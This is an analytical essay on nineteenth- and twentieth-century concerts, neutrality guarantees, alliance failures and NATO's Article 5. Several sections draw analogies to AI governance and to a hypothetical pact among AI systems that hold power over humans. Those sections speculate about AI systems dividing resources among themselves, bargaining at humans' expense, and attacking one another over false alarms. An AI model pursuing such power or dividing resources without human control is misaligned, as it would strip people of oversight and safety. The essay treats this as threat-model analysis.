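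Suppose, using invented numbers, that two powers deal with each other repeatedly and a single act of cheating ends their cooperation for good. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each power 3, cheating a cooperative partner gives 5, and mutual hostility gives each 1. A power does at least as well by cooperating as by cheating only if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 50%. If cheating gives only 3.5 and hostility gives −5, the required chance falls to 0.5/8.5, or about 6%.

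Trusting a partner is also less risky for a power when several other powers will help it if the partner cheats. Jervis thinks this may partly explain why cooperation collapsed so quickly after 1945, when only two great powers remained.

The Concert weakened as these conditions faded. Fewer statesmen remembered the war, France looked less dangerous, and each government remembered its own sacrifices better than those of the others. Confidence in the partnership could also encourage cheating. In the 1840s the French government sought more influence in Spain because it thought Britain would never break with France over it, and the dispute ended the two countries' good relations.

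Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, argues instead that the powers wanted much the same things as before, but territory was divided in a better way. At the Congress of Vienna, which redrew Europe's borders in 1814–15, each great power obtained benefits roughly in line with its military strength, so the strongest had little to gain by fighting. Any power that wanted more would have had to take it from others that had a reason to resist and enough combined strength to make it regret the attempt. Slantchev points out that the settlement therefore enforced itself without a system of collective security, because each power was defending its own interests.

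Other scholars doubt that the Concert did much. According to a paper published by RAND, realists argue either that it never existed or that it was high-minded talk with little effect on what states did. Edward Gulick, in a classic reading that Slantchev cites, attributes the peace to the balance of power. Nicu Popescu, of the European Council on Foreign Relations, adds that the Concert depended on its members' readiness to fight one another when diplomacy failed.

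The balance of power explains well why nobody tried to conquer Europe after Napoleon, but it explains less well why governments warned their rivals of unwelcome plans. Jervis can explain that restraint, but he says the Concert was in its strongest form only until 1822, and the peace lasted another 32 years. Memories of the war probably mattered most at the start, while satisfaction with the settlement did more to preserve the peace later.

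### What small states paid

The powers achieved this satisfaction partly by giving away other people's territory. At Vienna, Russia took most of Poland and Prussia took a large part of Saxony. The citizens of Genoa wanted their old republic back, but the powers gave the city to the king of Sardinia.

Small states also lost control of their own politics. Müller explains in *The Concert of Europe* that unrest in a small country tended to draw in the large ones, which competed for influence there and might end up fighting. The great powers therefore tried to suppress such unrest. In 1821 an Austrian army overthrew a constitutional government in Naples with Prussian and Russian approval, and in 1823 a French army did the same in Spain.

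The city of Kraków lost even more. In 1815 the powers had made it a free and neutral republic under the protection of Austria, Prussia and Russia. After a Polish uprising there in 1846, its three protectors agreed that Austria should annex it. Britain and France only protested. The guarantors ended Kraków's independence by agreement among themselves, without any outside power having defeated them.

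### Belgium, 1830–39

Belgium did much better. The Vienna settlement had joined it to the Netherlands as a barrier against France, but the Belgians rebelled in 1830. The five powers met in London, recognised Belgium's independence and made it permanently neutral, so that none of them could use it against another. They also promised not to seek "any augmentation of territory, any exclusive influence".

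The Dutch king rejected the terms and kept his troops in the citadel of Antwerp. In 1832 Belgium asked the powers to enforce the settlement. A French army besieged the citadel while British and French ships put pressure on Dutch trade, and the garrison surrendered. Austria, Prussia and Russia, which sympathized more with the Dutch king than with the rebels, refused to use force.

The Dutch finally accepted a treaty in April 1839. Belgium had to return parts of Limburg and Luxembourg that it had governed since the revolt, but in exchange all five powers guaranteed its independence and neutrality.

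### Luxembourg, 1867

The grand duke of Luxembourg was also the king of the Netherlands, but a Prussian garrison occupied Luxembourg's great fortress. In 1867 the French emperor, Napoleon III, tried to buy Luxembourg. Prussia objected, and France and Prussia came close to war. A conference opened in London on 7 May, and the powers signed a treaty four days later. Under the treaty, Prussia would withdraw its garrison, the fortress would be demolished, and Luxembourg would be neutral.

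The British foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, had wanted the powers merely to promise to respect this neutrality. Prussia insisted on a "collective guarantee", and Stanley gave way because he was sure that refusing would mean war. On 14 June he told the Commons that the guarantee was a case of "limited liability", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Britain would have to act if the other powers did, but it would not have to make up for those that held back.

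His father, the Earl of Derby, was prime minister and went further in the Lords six days later. According to Hansard, he said that only France and Prussia, both guarantors, were likely to invade Luxembourg, and that if either did, "the obligation on all the others would not accrue". He reasoned that a promise binding all the powers together could not take effect once one of them attacked. On this reading, Britain had promised to defend Luxembourg only against countries that were unlikely to invade it.

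Earl Granville replied that, if so, there had been a "complete mystification of some of the most distinguished diplomatists of Europe". He could not see why Prussia had been ready to fight for the guarantee if it promised so little. In May, The Spectator had already complained in *The "Collective Guarantee"* that Britain did not sincerely intend to enforce the guarantee.

Derby defended his reading on 4 July with a good legal argument, recorded in Hansard. On 30 March 1856 seven powers had guaranteed Turkey's independence "in common". Two weeks later Britain, Austria and France signed another treaty guaranteeing it "jointly and severally", which made each answerable alone as well as together. Derby argued that the second treaty would have been pointless if the first had already bound each of them separately. He added that Britain could not put a large enough army on the Continent to defend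 Luxembourg if Austria and Russia stayed out.

This argument supports Stanley's reading better than Derby's. The treaties of 1856 are good evidence that no power had to act alone, but they do not show that an attacker could release everyone else by breaking its own promise. Lord Houghton quoted an Oxford professor who objected that, on such a reading, Luxembourg could call for help only when nobody could give it. Earl Russell accepted that Britain had no strict legal duty to act alone, but he thought the powers would be morally obliged to tell an invader to leave, and to fight if it refused. He also warned that Prussians were already saying it was useless to sign a treaty with England.

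Derby was inconsistent about the older promises too. Two days after the conference, according to Hansard's *Duchy of Luxemburg*, he also called the 1839 guarantee of Luxembourg to the Dutch king collective. By 20 June he was calling it "joint and several", like Belgium's. The change made the new promise look weaker, which suited a government whose critics thought it had promised too much.

A collective promise can prevent free-riding. In the six-system illustration, suppose each of the five guarantors promises to act only if the other four do. Any system that stays out then releases the rest and lets the attack succeed. If each guarantor gains 3 when the attack is stopped and loses 2 by acting, each does better by joining. But this condition also gives every guarantor a veto. If each has an independent 90% chance of being willing to act, all five will be willing only 59% of the time, although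 at least three, enough to stop the attacker, will be willing 99% of the time. On Derby's reading, the guarantors would have no duty to act even if all five agreed, because the attacker had signed the promise too.

### August 1914

German troops occupied Luxembourg on 2 August 1914, as a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia grew into a European war. That evening Germany gave Belgium twelve hours to agree to let its army through. Belgium refused, and the invasion began on 4 August. Britain demanded that Germany respect Belgium's neutrality and declared war that night when it got no satisfactory answer.

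Britain did nothing to defend Luxembourg. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, had the country's treaty examined and concluded that "the violation of Luxemburg entailed no obligation upon us to take action", as quoted in *A Popular History of The Great War*. The loophole that ministers had explained 47 years earlier covered exactly what Germany had done.

The difference in wording is therefore an obvious explanation for Britain's different responses, but Britain also had a much stronger interest in Belgium. Belgian ports face the Thames estuary across a narrow stretch of sea, and British governments had long tried to prevent a strong rival from controlling that coast. Luxembourg is small and landlocked. A member of parliament made the same comparison in the 1867 debate, saying that nobody could claim French or German possession of Luxembourg would threaten British interests.

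Grey used both arguments in his speech to the Commons on 3 August (Hansard, 1914). He spoke of honour and treaty obligations, and warned that if Belgium lost its independence, Holland and then Denmark might follow, leaving a single power in control of the coast opposite Britain. He quoted William Gladstone, who as prime minister in 1870 had rejected the idea that a guarantee binds every party whatever its circumstances at the time. Asquith, the prime minister, had told the king on 30 July that the cabinet thought Belgium would be a question "rather of policy than of legal obligation".

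Britain had also begun to commit itself before Germany invaded Belgium. On 2 August Grey promised France that the British fleet would protect the French coast if German warships came through the Channel or the North Sea to attack it. No treaty obliged Britain to do this. A government speaker in Hansard's *The European Crisis* compared the promise to the Monroe Doctrine, under which the United States opposed European intervention in the Americas.

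The behaviour of the other guarantors also suggests that interest was more important than wording:

| Guarantor and case | Form of promise | Interest in enforcing it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and France, Belgium, 1832 | Individual | Strong | Forced the Dutch out of Antwerp |
| Austria, Prussia and Russia, Belgium, 1832 | Individual | Weak | Refused to use force |
| Britain, Belgium, 1914 | Individual | Strong | Went to war |
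| Austria-Hungary, Belgium, 1914 | Individual | None; it was Germany's ally | Declared war on Belgium |
| Britain, Luxembourg, 1914 | Collective | Weak | Did nothing |

The descriptions of the 1832 promises follow Derby, who said in 1867 that the powers had bound themselves "severally and individually" to the Belgian settlement. No individual promise in these cases led a guarantor to fight without a strong interest of its own. The comparison lacks a case of a collective promise where the guarantor had a strong interest. Belgium also had an army and fought back, while Luxembourg had a few hundred soldiers and could only protest.

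But the treaty probably affected how many people in Britain supported the war. Ramsay MacDonald, who led the Labour MPs, opposed Grey in the debate and thought talk of honour usually accompanied bad wars. He still said his party would support the government if it confined the war to helping Belgium. Several cabinet ministers had been ready to resign rather than fight for France, but only two did. Belgium's treaty gave people who rejected Grey's strategic case a different reason to fight. A stronger promise to Luxembourg might have embarrassed the government, but it is hard to believe Britain would have gone to war for Luxembourg alone.

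The guarantee did not prevent the invasion of Belgium. Germany occupied almost all of the country for four years, and Belgium regained its independence only after Germany's defeat in 1918.

### Concerts among states that build AI

In *The New Concert of Powers*, Haass and Kupchan (2021) proposed reviving the model for today's great powers. The members would be the United States, China, India, Russia, Japan and the European Union, according to the New Statesman (2021). Democracies and autocracies would take part as equals and seek consensus instead of voting. Stewart Patrick, then a colleague of both men at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the case seductive but "ultimately unpersuasive". Less than a year later, Russia, one of the six proposed members, invaded Ukraine, which would have had no seat of its own.

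More recent proposals apply similar ideas to AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the size of AI training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Because they would not trust one another, they would rely heavily on verification. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* describes a plan in which member countries could also use export controls or sanctions to deter outsiders from building superintelligence.

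*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) offers weaker states an alternative to accepting whatever the strongest decide. Countries it calls "bridge powers" would share computing infrastructure and research to reach the frontier of AI themselves and gain more influence over how the world governs it.

These agreements would be among governments and would control the people and companies that build AI. In a concert of AI systems, the systems would be the members, and humans would be in the position of Belgium or Luxembourg.

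Jervis's theory is discouraging for both kinds of agreement. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, notes that if concerts form only after great wars, nobody can build one to prevent such a war. Chatham House similarly suggests that governments may agree on durable rules for AI only in response to a crisis. However, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that the major powers are already beginning to agree about AI's most catastrophic risks, though they are still far from promising to act together.

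AI systems might form a concert after jointly defeating one that had tried to dominate them. Humans would have to survive that conflict before the concert could protect them. According to Slantchev's theory, the systems could form a concert without a war if they divided computing power, energy and other resources in a way that satisfied the strongest. But the division has to match what each could win by fighting, and AI systems may gain or lose strength much faster than nineteenth-century states did. Such a division would also leave humans with very little if they were weak.

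### A few strong systems or a pact open to all

A small concert can decide faster because fewer members have to agree. The powers settled Luxembourg's status in less than a week in 1867. But the same method took more than eight years to reach a final treaty on Belgium, and it failed in July 1914 when Germany rejected Grey's proposal for a conference. AI systems could exchange messages in seconds, but a concert of them would still be slow if one member refused to discuss its own conduct. An open pact would have more members to consult, though it could let any three act without waiting for the rest.

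Free-riding is easier to prevent in a small group. If a concert has three members and stopping an attacker takes all three, each is indispensable and can see whether the others are contributing. But if one of the three attacks, the remaining two are too few to stop it. A concert would therefore protect humans better against minor systems than against its own members, which would be the most dangerous systems. An open pact could gather more strength against a powerful violator, but it would have more free-riding.

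Minor systems would probably also accept an open pact's decisions more readily. If they had joined voluntarily and had a say in the rules, they would have more reason to stop trading with a violator. A concert would have to persuade or force them to follow decisions they had no part in making. Their acceptance matters for enforcement as well as fairness, because small suppliers could keep an attacker running if enough of them ignored the strong systems' decisions.

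The greatest danger of a concert is that the strong will settle their disputes at the expense of the weak. Each of the great powers preferred a neutral Belgium to one controlled by a rival. Humans might be safe for a similar reason if they owned data centres or power stations that no AI system wanted another to have. But rivals can also agree on who gets what, as the three protectors of Kraków did when they let Austria take the city. An open pact would not rule out such a deal, but more systems would have to agree to it or be kept from interfering.

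In 1866 Belgium nearly became part of a bargain between France and Prussia, two of the powers that had guaranteed its neutrality. The French ambassador in Berlin drafted a treaty under which Prussia would help France take both Luxembourg and Belgium. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian leader, kept the draft and had it published in 1870, when France and Prussia went to war. Britain, under Gladstone, then signed a separate treaty with each of them, agreeing that if either violated Belgium's neutrality, Britain would join the other in defending it.

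Neither army invaded Belgium in that war. The new treaties avoided Derby's loophole because each one specified the possible attacker and how Britain would respond. AI guarantors could make similar promises about one another, so that a single violator could not cancel everyone's duty. Britain made its promises because it wanted to keep France and Prussia from controlling Belgium, and an AI system would need a comparable reason to promise to protect humans.

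## The alliances of 1914 and the 1930s: drawn in or standing aside

Most of the guarantors described so far did too little for the states they had promised to protect, but alliances can also lead states to do too much. In 1914 Austria-Hungary's war on Serbia became a war among five great powers within about a week. In 1938, by contrast, Britain and France let Germany break up Czechoslovakia, although France had a treaty to defend it.

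In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz traced both outcomes to multipolarity, a system of several roughly equal powers. In such a system, a state may need an ally so badly that it has to follow that ally into any war, however foolish. This is called chain-ganging. Or a state may leave others to confront a shared threat, which is called buck-passing. Waltz thought a world of two superpowers avoided both problems, because neither superpower would depend on allies for its survival and no ally could confront the other superpower in its place.

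Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, objected that if a theory predicts both too much loyalty to allies and too little, a government cannot use it to decide which mistake to guard against. They argued that governments make one mistake or the other depending on whether they believe attack or defence has the advantage.

### Why an ally matters more in a short war

Suppose state A is allied with B, and C attacks B. If attack has the advantage, C may conquer B within weeks and then use its whole army, along with the weapons and factories it has captured, against A. A's help is useful only if it comes at once, so A has to promise it in advance and fight without stopping to ask who started the quarrel. B can then act recklessly. A can't restrain B by threatening to stay out, because B's defeat would leave A alone against C.

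If defence has the advantage, B can probably hold out alone for a long time. Even if C wins, its army will be worn down while A's is intact. A can therefore wait, and may finish the war stronger than either.

Christensen and Snyder think governments were almost exactly wrong both times about how the war would go. In 1914 they expected quick victories and got four years of trench warfare. In the late 1930s they expected another stalemate, but Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. One explanation is that people expected the next war to resemble the last. Another is that generals, who tend to favour attack, were freer from civilian control before 1914. In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera describes the generals' faith in attack as a cult that swept through Europe.

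### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Many leaders in Vienna wanted to use the murder to justify crushing Serbia. Russia might come to Serbia's aid, so Austria-Hungary first asked Germany for support. On 5 July Kaiser Wilhelm II promised it even if war with Russia followed, which historians call the "blank cheque". According to 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, Austro-Hungarian ministers agreed on 7 July, with one dissenter, to make demands so severe that Serbia would almost certainly refuse.

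Austria-Hungary delivered its demands to Serbia on 23 July, as the French president, Raymond Poincaré, was sailing home from a visit to Russia. Its leaders feared that he and the tsar would be more likely to go to war if they could discuss the demands in person. Russia began military preparations the next day. Western Front Association's *The July crisis, 1914* reports that Russia planned at first to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, and only if it invaded Serbia. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later.

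Germany's conduct fits the theory in part. Under an earlier plan, Germany would have held a defensive line against France and made a limited attack on Russia, so a war over the Balkans might have stayed in the east. By 1914 German generals planned to defeat France first, partly because they overestimated how easily the French could break through. This left few German troops facing Russia and made Austria-Hungary's army more important to Germany. Stibbe points out in *War* that it also meant a war with Russia would very likely have to begin with an attack on France.

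But Germany followed its ally willingly. When the German ambassador in Vienna advised caution, the Kaiser called this "very stupid". Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg thought that Germany could still win a war with Russia, whose army was growing. He hoped that if France persuaded Russia to back down, the crisis would divide the two countries. Germany also rejected a British offer to mediate, according to *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's last years. Mulligan (2015) writes in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary* that Bethmann Hollweg and the Kaiser tried to amend their promise only in late July, and failed.

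Russia's commitment to France fits much better. In 1910 Russian staff officers expected Germany to attack Russia first if war came over the Balkans, yet they refused to promise France an early offensive. They later expected the main German attack in the west. That gave them a reason to let the French do the fighting, but they now feared that France would collapse within weeks and leave Germany free to turn east. So in August 1914 Russian troops invaded East Prussia before their supply trains were ready. Germany moved two army corps east to meet them, which may have helped France slightly. At Tannenberg the Germans encircled and destroyed a Russian army of about 100,000 men.

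The theory explains less well why Russia supported Serbia. Russia could have survived Serbia's defeat, whereas it might not have survived France's. It wanted influence in the Balkans, and it had already backed down over Bosnia in 1909.

French leaders had become more afraid of losing Russia than of being drawn into its quarrels. Russia had given them little support in a dispute with Germany over Morocco in 1911. During a Balkan crisis the next year, Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also", and his war minister complained that Russia was responding too weakly to Austria-Hungary. Historians still disagree about how much encouragement France gave in July 1914. By August France had few choices left, because Germany's war plan required attacking it.

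Britain, protected by the Channel and its fleet, was slower to commit itself. It went to war over Belgium but at first sent only a small army, expecting France and Russia to do most of the fighting. Christensen and Snyder would predict this of a state that could survive its allies' early defeats.

### Czechoslovakia, 1938

Czechoslovakia had treaties of assistance with France and the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union had to help only if France did. In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking border region that contained much of the country's fortifications. Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich to let him have it. The Czechoslovak government had no part in the negotiations.

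France gave up a strong military position. According to Christensen and Snyder, Germany needed most of its army to defeat Czechoslovakia's 34 divisions and would have had only eight in the west, where France would have outnumbered it seven to one. Germany's western fortifications had 517 bunkers. A year later, when France did go to war over Poland, the fortifications had 11,283 bunkers and 35 divisions available to defend them. By then Germany had occupied the rest of the Czech lands and taken over the Czechoslovak army's weapons and the Škoda arms works.

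French leaders thought they would lose a long war against Germany if they fought alone, but could win a defensive one with Britain fully engaged. Britain offered no such help in 1938. Its leaders believed that the Channel and the Maginot Line, France's border defences, gave them time to find out what Hitler wanted. Both governments could stand aside as long as they believed that France could hold out, even if Czechoslovakia could not.

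However, the French army's estimates changed with the audience. General Maurice Gamelin, the chief of staff, told French politicians that attacking Germany's fortifications would be "a modernized Somme", a repeat of the terrible 1916 battle. He told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that a joint offensive would surely succeed. He also expected the Germans to overrun the elaborate Czech fortifications easily. Christensen and Snyder accept that the wish to pass the buck seems to have driven these estimates, rather than the other way round. They reply that a government concerned only with avoiding casualties would not have guaranteed Poland in 1939. This is a fair point about Poland, but France's behaviour in 1938 is still weak evidence for their theory.

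Stalin is a better example. His offer to help Czechoslovakia if France did would have left France with most of the fighting, because Poland lay between the Soviet and German armies. In August 1939 he signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler. He expected France and Britain to resist Germany for a long time, and to weaken it even if they lost. According to his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin asked when France fell in 1940, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" Christensen and Snyder give little weight to the distrust between communist and capitalist governments, because republican France had also allied with autocratic Russia before 1914. But the tsars had not called for revolution in France, so ideology probably mattered more than Christensen and Snyder allow.

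Fear of bombing also complicates the theory. Chamberlain overestimated what German bombers could do to British cities, which made him less willing to fight for Czechoslovakia. Christensen and Snyder say better fighter defences later made it easier for him to guarantee Poland, but he gave the guarantee in March 1939 and became confident in those defences only by mid-year. Guarantors can therefore be drawn into a war when a powerful means of attack threatens an ally they need, but kept out when it threatens them directly.

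| Decision | What leaders expected | Fit with the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Germany backs Austria-Hungary, July 1914 | A war Germany could win now but perhaps not later | Partial, because Germany had aims of its own |
| Russia backs Serbia, July 1914 | Loss of influence if Serbia fell | Weak, because Russia could survive without Serbia |
| Russia invades East Prussia, August 1914 | France might collapse within weeks | Strong |
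| France backs Russia, 1912–14 | A quick decision on the Franco-German border | Fairly strong, though the clearest evidence is from 1912 |
| Britain and France abandon Czechoslovakia, 1938 | France could hold out, but bombers might devastate cities | Mixed |
| The Soviet Union stands aside, 1939 | A long war in the west | Strong |

### Did alliances cause the war of 1914?

Tierney (2011) argues in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* that alliances did not draw states into war in 1914. In a passage that the international relations website E-IR quotes, he describes chain-ganging as a relationship between a hawk, which acts recklessly because it expects support, and a dove, which reluctantly follows to avoid losing its ally. Germany does not seem to have been a reluctant follower of this kind in July 1914.

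Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they had never tried to explain why wars began, only why they spread across the continent. The distinction is useful, but they were less careful about it in their original article, where they wrote that Germany's dependence on Austria-Hungary made the outbreak of a war in eastern Europe more likely.

Lieber (2007) makes a more damaging criticism in *The New History of World War I*. He argues that German leaders deliberately provoked the war to dominate Europe and expected it to be long and bloody. If he is right, a belief in quick victory cannot explain Germany's actions, although it might still explain Russia's rush to help France.

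Lieber's view of German aims dates back at least to the 1960s, when the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that his country's leaders had planned an aggressive war from December 1912. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, this had become the orthodox view by the 1970s, but later research weakened it. Christopher Clark and Thomas Otte, who each published a major study around the war's centenary, judge several governments differently, but neither assigns most of the responsibility to any one of them.

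The same alliances had existed during earlier crises that ended peacefully. France gave Russia only lukewarm support over Bosnia in 1909, and in 1912 Russian leaders believed that Germany was restraining Austria-Hungary. In 1914 Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary instead. Chain-ganging therefore explains well why a Balkan war spread to France and Russia, but it explains poorly why Austria-Hungary and Germany were willing to start it.

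### War by false alarm

An AI system that had promised to protect humans would be in much the same position as Russia was with Serbia, because it could probably survive the humans' defeat. Losing another AI system that supplied its electricity or helped defend it might threaten it far more. Chain-ganging is therefore more likely among the pact's AI members than between them and humans. A pact that also protected its AI members from one another would increase this danger.

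Suppose a software fault shuts down a hospital and the pact's monitors blame one of the AI systems. If the other members believe that whoever strikes first will win, they may disable the suspect before checking. The suspect's partners may then strike back because they expect to be next. Humans would suffer as the systems fought over data centres and power grids, even if every member was trying to keep its promise. Serbia suffered similarly in the First World War. Russia went to war partly on its behalf, but enemy armies overran Serbia in 1915, and it lost a larger share of its people than any great power did.

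Members might act on poor evidence if checking it could make them too late, as the numbers from the earlier illustration can show. Suppose a guarantor gains 1 if it helps stop a real attack in time, loses 20 if the response comes too late, and loses 10 if the pact attacks an innocent system. If checking the alarm first creates a 90% chance of being too late, the guarantor does better by striking at once whenever it thinks the alarm is at least 35% likely to be real, so it would be willing to start a war over an alarm that was probably false. If checking creates only a 5% chance of being too late, it should check first unless it is more than 90% sure the alarm is real.

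The effect of speed depends on whether the attack or the help is faster. AI systems might finish an attack in minutes, before any human could review the evidence, but the guarantors might also detect it and respond within minutes. Striking first seems to be an advantage in cyber conflict, because a secret flaw in a rival's software is useful only until the rival repairs it. Attackers can also pose as somebody else, which makes false alarms more likely. But an attacker can rarely be sure that a cyber attack will work, and the victim may recover within days.

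An AI system with copies in many countries could survive the loss of several data centres, so its allies would have less need to rush to its defence. But if all the copies share the same flaw, a single attack might disable them all. An attacker could also fill captured data centres with copies of itself, gaining strength from each success as Germany did when it took over the Škoda arms works.

If AI systems can restore themselves from backups after an attack but humans cannot, each AI guarantor can safely wait for another to act while people die. The guarantors would be in a position like that of Britain in 1938, which felt safe behind the Channel, while humans would be as exposed as Czechoslovakia was.

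All this is reasoning by analogy, since no war between AI systems has tested it. Christensen and Snyder's theory rests mainly on two crises on one continent, and they warn that it may apply less well to sea and air power. In the Europe they describe, a state's neighbour was often its enemy, and an ally could help by attacking that enemy from behind. AI systems connected to the same networks may have no front or rear. The governments of 1914 and 1938 also misjudged weapons that many of their officers had used or seen in war, so AI systems could easily misjudge weapons that nobody has used.

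Christensen and Snyder also suggest that a strong defence can keep the peace when it protects the likely victim. In the late 1880s Germany attacked nobody, perhaps because each of its opponents looked too strong to conquer. Hospitals and power stations would likewise be harder to attack if people could run them without a network connection. Guarantors would then have more time to check an alarm, but also more time to wait for someone else to act.

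## NATO's Article 5: how far a mutual-defence promise is automatic

In 1938 France did not fight for Czechoslovakia, despite their treaty. When twelve Western governments signed the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949, they wanted a promise of help that the Soviet Union would believe and that their own parliaments would accept. The treaty, whose central promise is Article 5, created NATO, a collective defence alliance that now has 32 members.

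### What the text requires

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty (United Nations, 1949), an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America "shall be considered an attack against them all". Each ally "will assist" the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Helping is compulsory, but each ally chooses the kind and amount of help it gives. It must act "forthwith" and aim to restore the area's security, so an ally that thought military force was necessary could not honestly send only relief supplies. But the treaty gives no court or council the power to overrule an ally's judgement.

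Under Article 11, members carry out the treaty's provisions "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes". A government that needs a parliamentary vote to send troops may therefore wait for one.

*NATO's Response to Aggression*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, interprets the words "they agree that" in Article 5 to mean that all the allies vote on whether an armed attack has occurred. That interpretation fits NATO's practice better than the treaty's text. The words record what members promised in 1949, and nothing in the article stops a member from sending help before the allies meet. For a joint response, however, the allies would want the North Atlantic Council to decide, which requires every member's consent.

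Article 5 does not say that the attacker must be an outsider, but because NATO decides by consensus, an ally that attacked another could block a joint decision, as Japan did at the League of Nations in 1931. The treaty also limits the territory it covers. Britain could not invoke Article 5 when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, because the islands lie far south of the treaty area.

### Why the Senate would not accept an automatic duty

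Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had already made a stronger promise than Article 5 in the Brussels Treaty of March 1948. If one of them was attacked, the others would give it "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". They hoped the United States would promise something similar.

American senators objected because their constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and an automatic duty to fight after an attack in Europe would have bypassed it. They also feared that an ally might draw the United States into the ally's own quarrel. The treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which had kept the country out of the League of Nations partly because of the obligation in Article 10 of the Covenant. Two leading senators, Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, preferred not to mention military action at all. Dean Acheson, the secretary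 of state, persuaded them to accept armed force as one action an ally might think necessary. The website PolicyRisk gives a similar explanation for the final wording, but applies it to every member's legislature. The Senate approved the treaty in July 1949 by 82 votes to 13.

Congress kept less control than the senators had wanted. In June 1950 President Truman sent American forces to fight in Korea without asking Congress to declare war, even though the United States had no defence treaty with South Korea. The freedom to decide can therefore speed up help or delay it, depending on who decides.

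### September 2001

The allies have invoked Article 5 only once, in response to an attack on the United States. On 12 September 2001, the day after al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in New York, Washington and Pennsylvania, the Council agreed that Article 5 would apply if the attack had come from abroad. American officials presented their evidence on 2 October, and NATO confirmed the decision that day.

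Two days later the allies granted eight American requests, including those for intelligence, the use of ports and airfields, and permission to fly over their territory. Law & More's *NATO Treaty* names two operations that followed. In Eagle Assist, seven NATO radar aircraft with crews from 13 countries patrolled American skies until May 2002. In Active Endeavour, allied ships looked for terrorists in the Mediterranean.

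This help required little of the allies, partly because the United States did not ask for much more. It chose to run the war in Afghanistan itself with partners it selected, including Britain. NATO took command of the international force there only in August 2003, under a UN mandate rather than Article 5. The allies then sacrificed much more. About 2,400 Americans and more than 1,000 soldiers from other countries died in the war, including over 40 from Denmark, which had fewer than six million people.

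In 2001, the allies did more than the treaty required. But al-Qaeda had no army that could invade an ally in return, so their response is weak evidence of what they would do if Russia attacked one of them.

### Joint command, nuclear weapons and reputation

Because Article 5 leaves so much open, NATO members have given each other further reasons to expect help. An American officer has commanded NATO's forces in Europe since 1951. In peacetime, governments assign troops to common plans and practise those plans together. An ally can still keep its troops at home, but it would have to withdraw them from a plan the others rely on.

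The United States also keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries and has long implied that it might use nuclear weapons to defend its allies. But the Soviet Union could have responded by destroying American cities. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked President Kennedy whether he would really trade New York for Paris. France was already building its own nuclear weapons so that its defence would not depend on America's willingness to take that risk.

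Abandoning an ally may also make it harder for a government to form alliances later. A 2008 study by Douglas Gibler, reported in *Previous commitments & future promises*, found that leaders who had broken earlier agreements were less likely to form new alliances. However, Henry argues in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that other allies do not always object to disloyalty, and may even encourage it if they fear a wider war more than abandonment. The damage to a guarantor's reputation therefore depends on what its remaining partners wanted. If AI systems thought that defending humans was too dangerous, they might trust a guarantor more after it declined to defend them.

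### Soldiers in the line of attack

The economist Thomas Schelling made the best-known case for stationing troops where an attacker would have to kill them. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he asked what 7,000 American soldiers could do in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. They could not have stopped the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and after that the United States could not have stayed out. Such a force is called a tripwire because it is meant to set off a larger response.

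Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, think this exaggerates what a small force can do. Governments have often lost soldiers without escalating to a larger war. The United States withdrew from Beirut after losing troops there in 1983, and from Somalia after the fighting in Mogadishu in 1993. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15%. None of these men was defending an ally that the United States had promised by treaty to protect, so the public might react more strongly to deaths in a NATO country.

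Even an attacker that expects a response may hope to win before it arrives. Reiter and Poast's main evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September North Korea estimated the number of American troops at between 500 and 2,400. In April 1950 Stalin approved an invasion, insisting that it be too fast for the Americans "to come to their senses".

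The withdrawal probably influenced Stalin, but the Soviet Union had also tested its first atomic bomb, and the communists had won the civil war in China. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the withdrawal was enough to cause the invasion. The few hundred Americans who stayed were mostly advisers, and the United States had made no clear promise to fight. Korea is therefore better evidence that a large force deters an attack than that a tripwire backed by a treaty fails to deter one.

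Reiter and Poast's other historical cases are harder to judge. They argue that a substantial British force in Belgium might have prevented the German invasion of 1914. Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised the original German plan, wrote in 1912 that the march would be "very difficult" if the English army was present. But Belgium's neutrality was an obstacle to stationing troops there, and nobody can test what Germany would have done. Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to invade West Berlin, so Reiter and Poast conclude that the garrison there had no attack to deter. But Soviet leaders might have made no plan because they already thought an attack was too dangerous.

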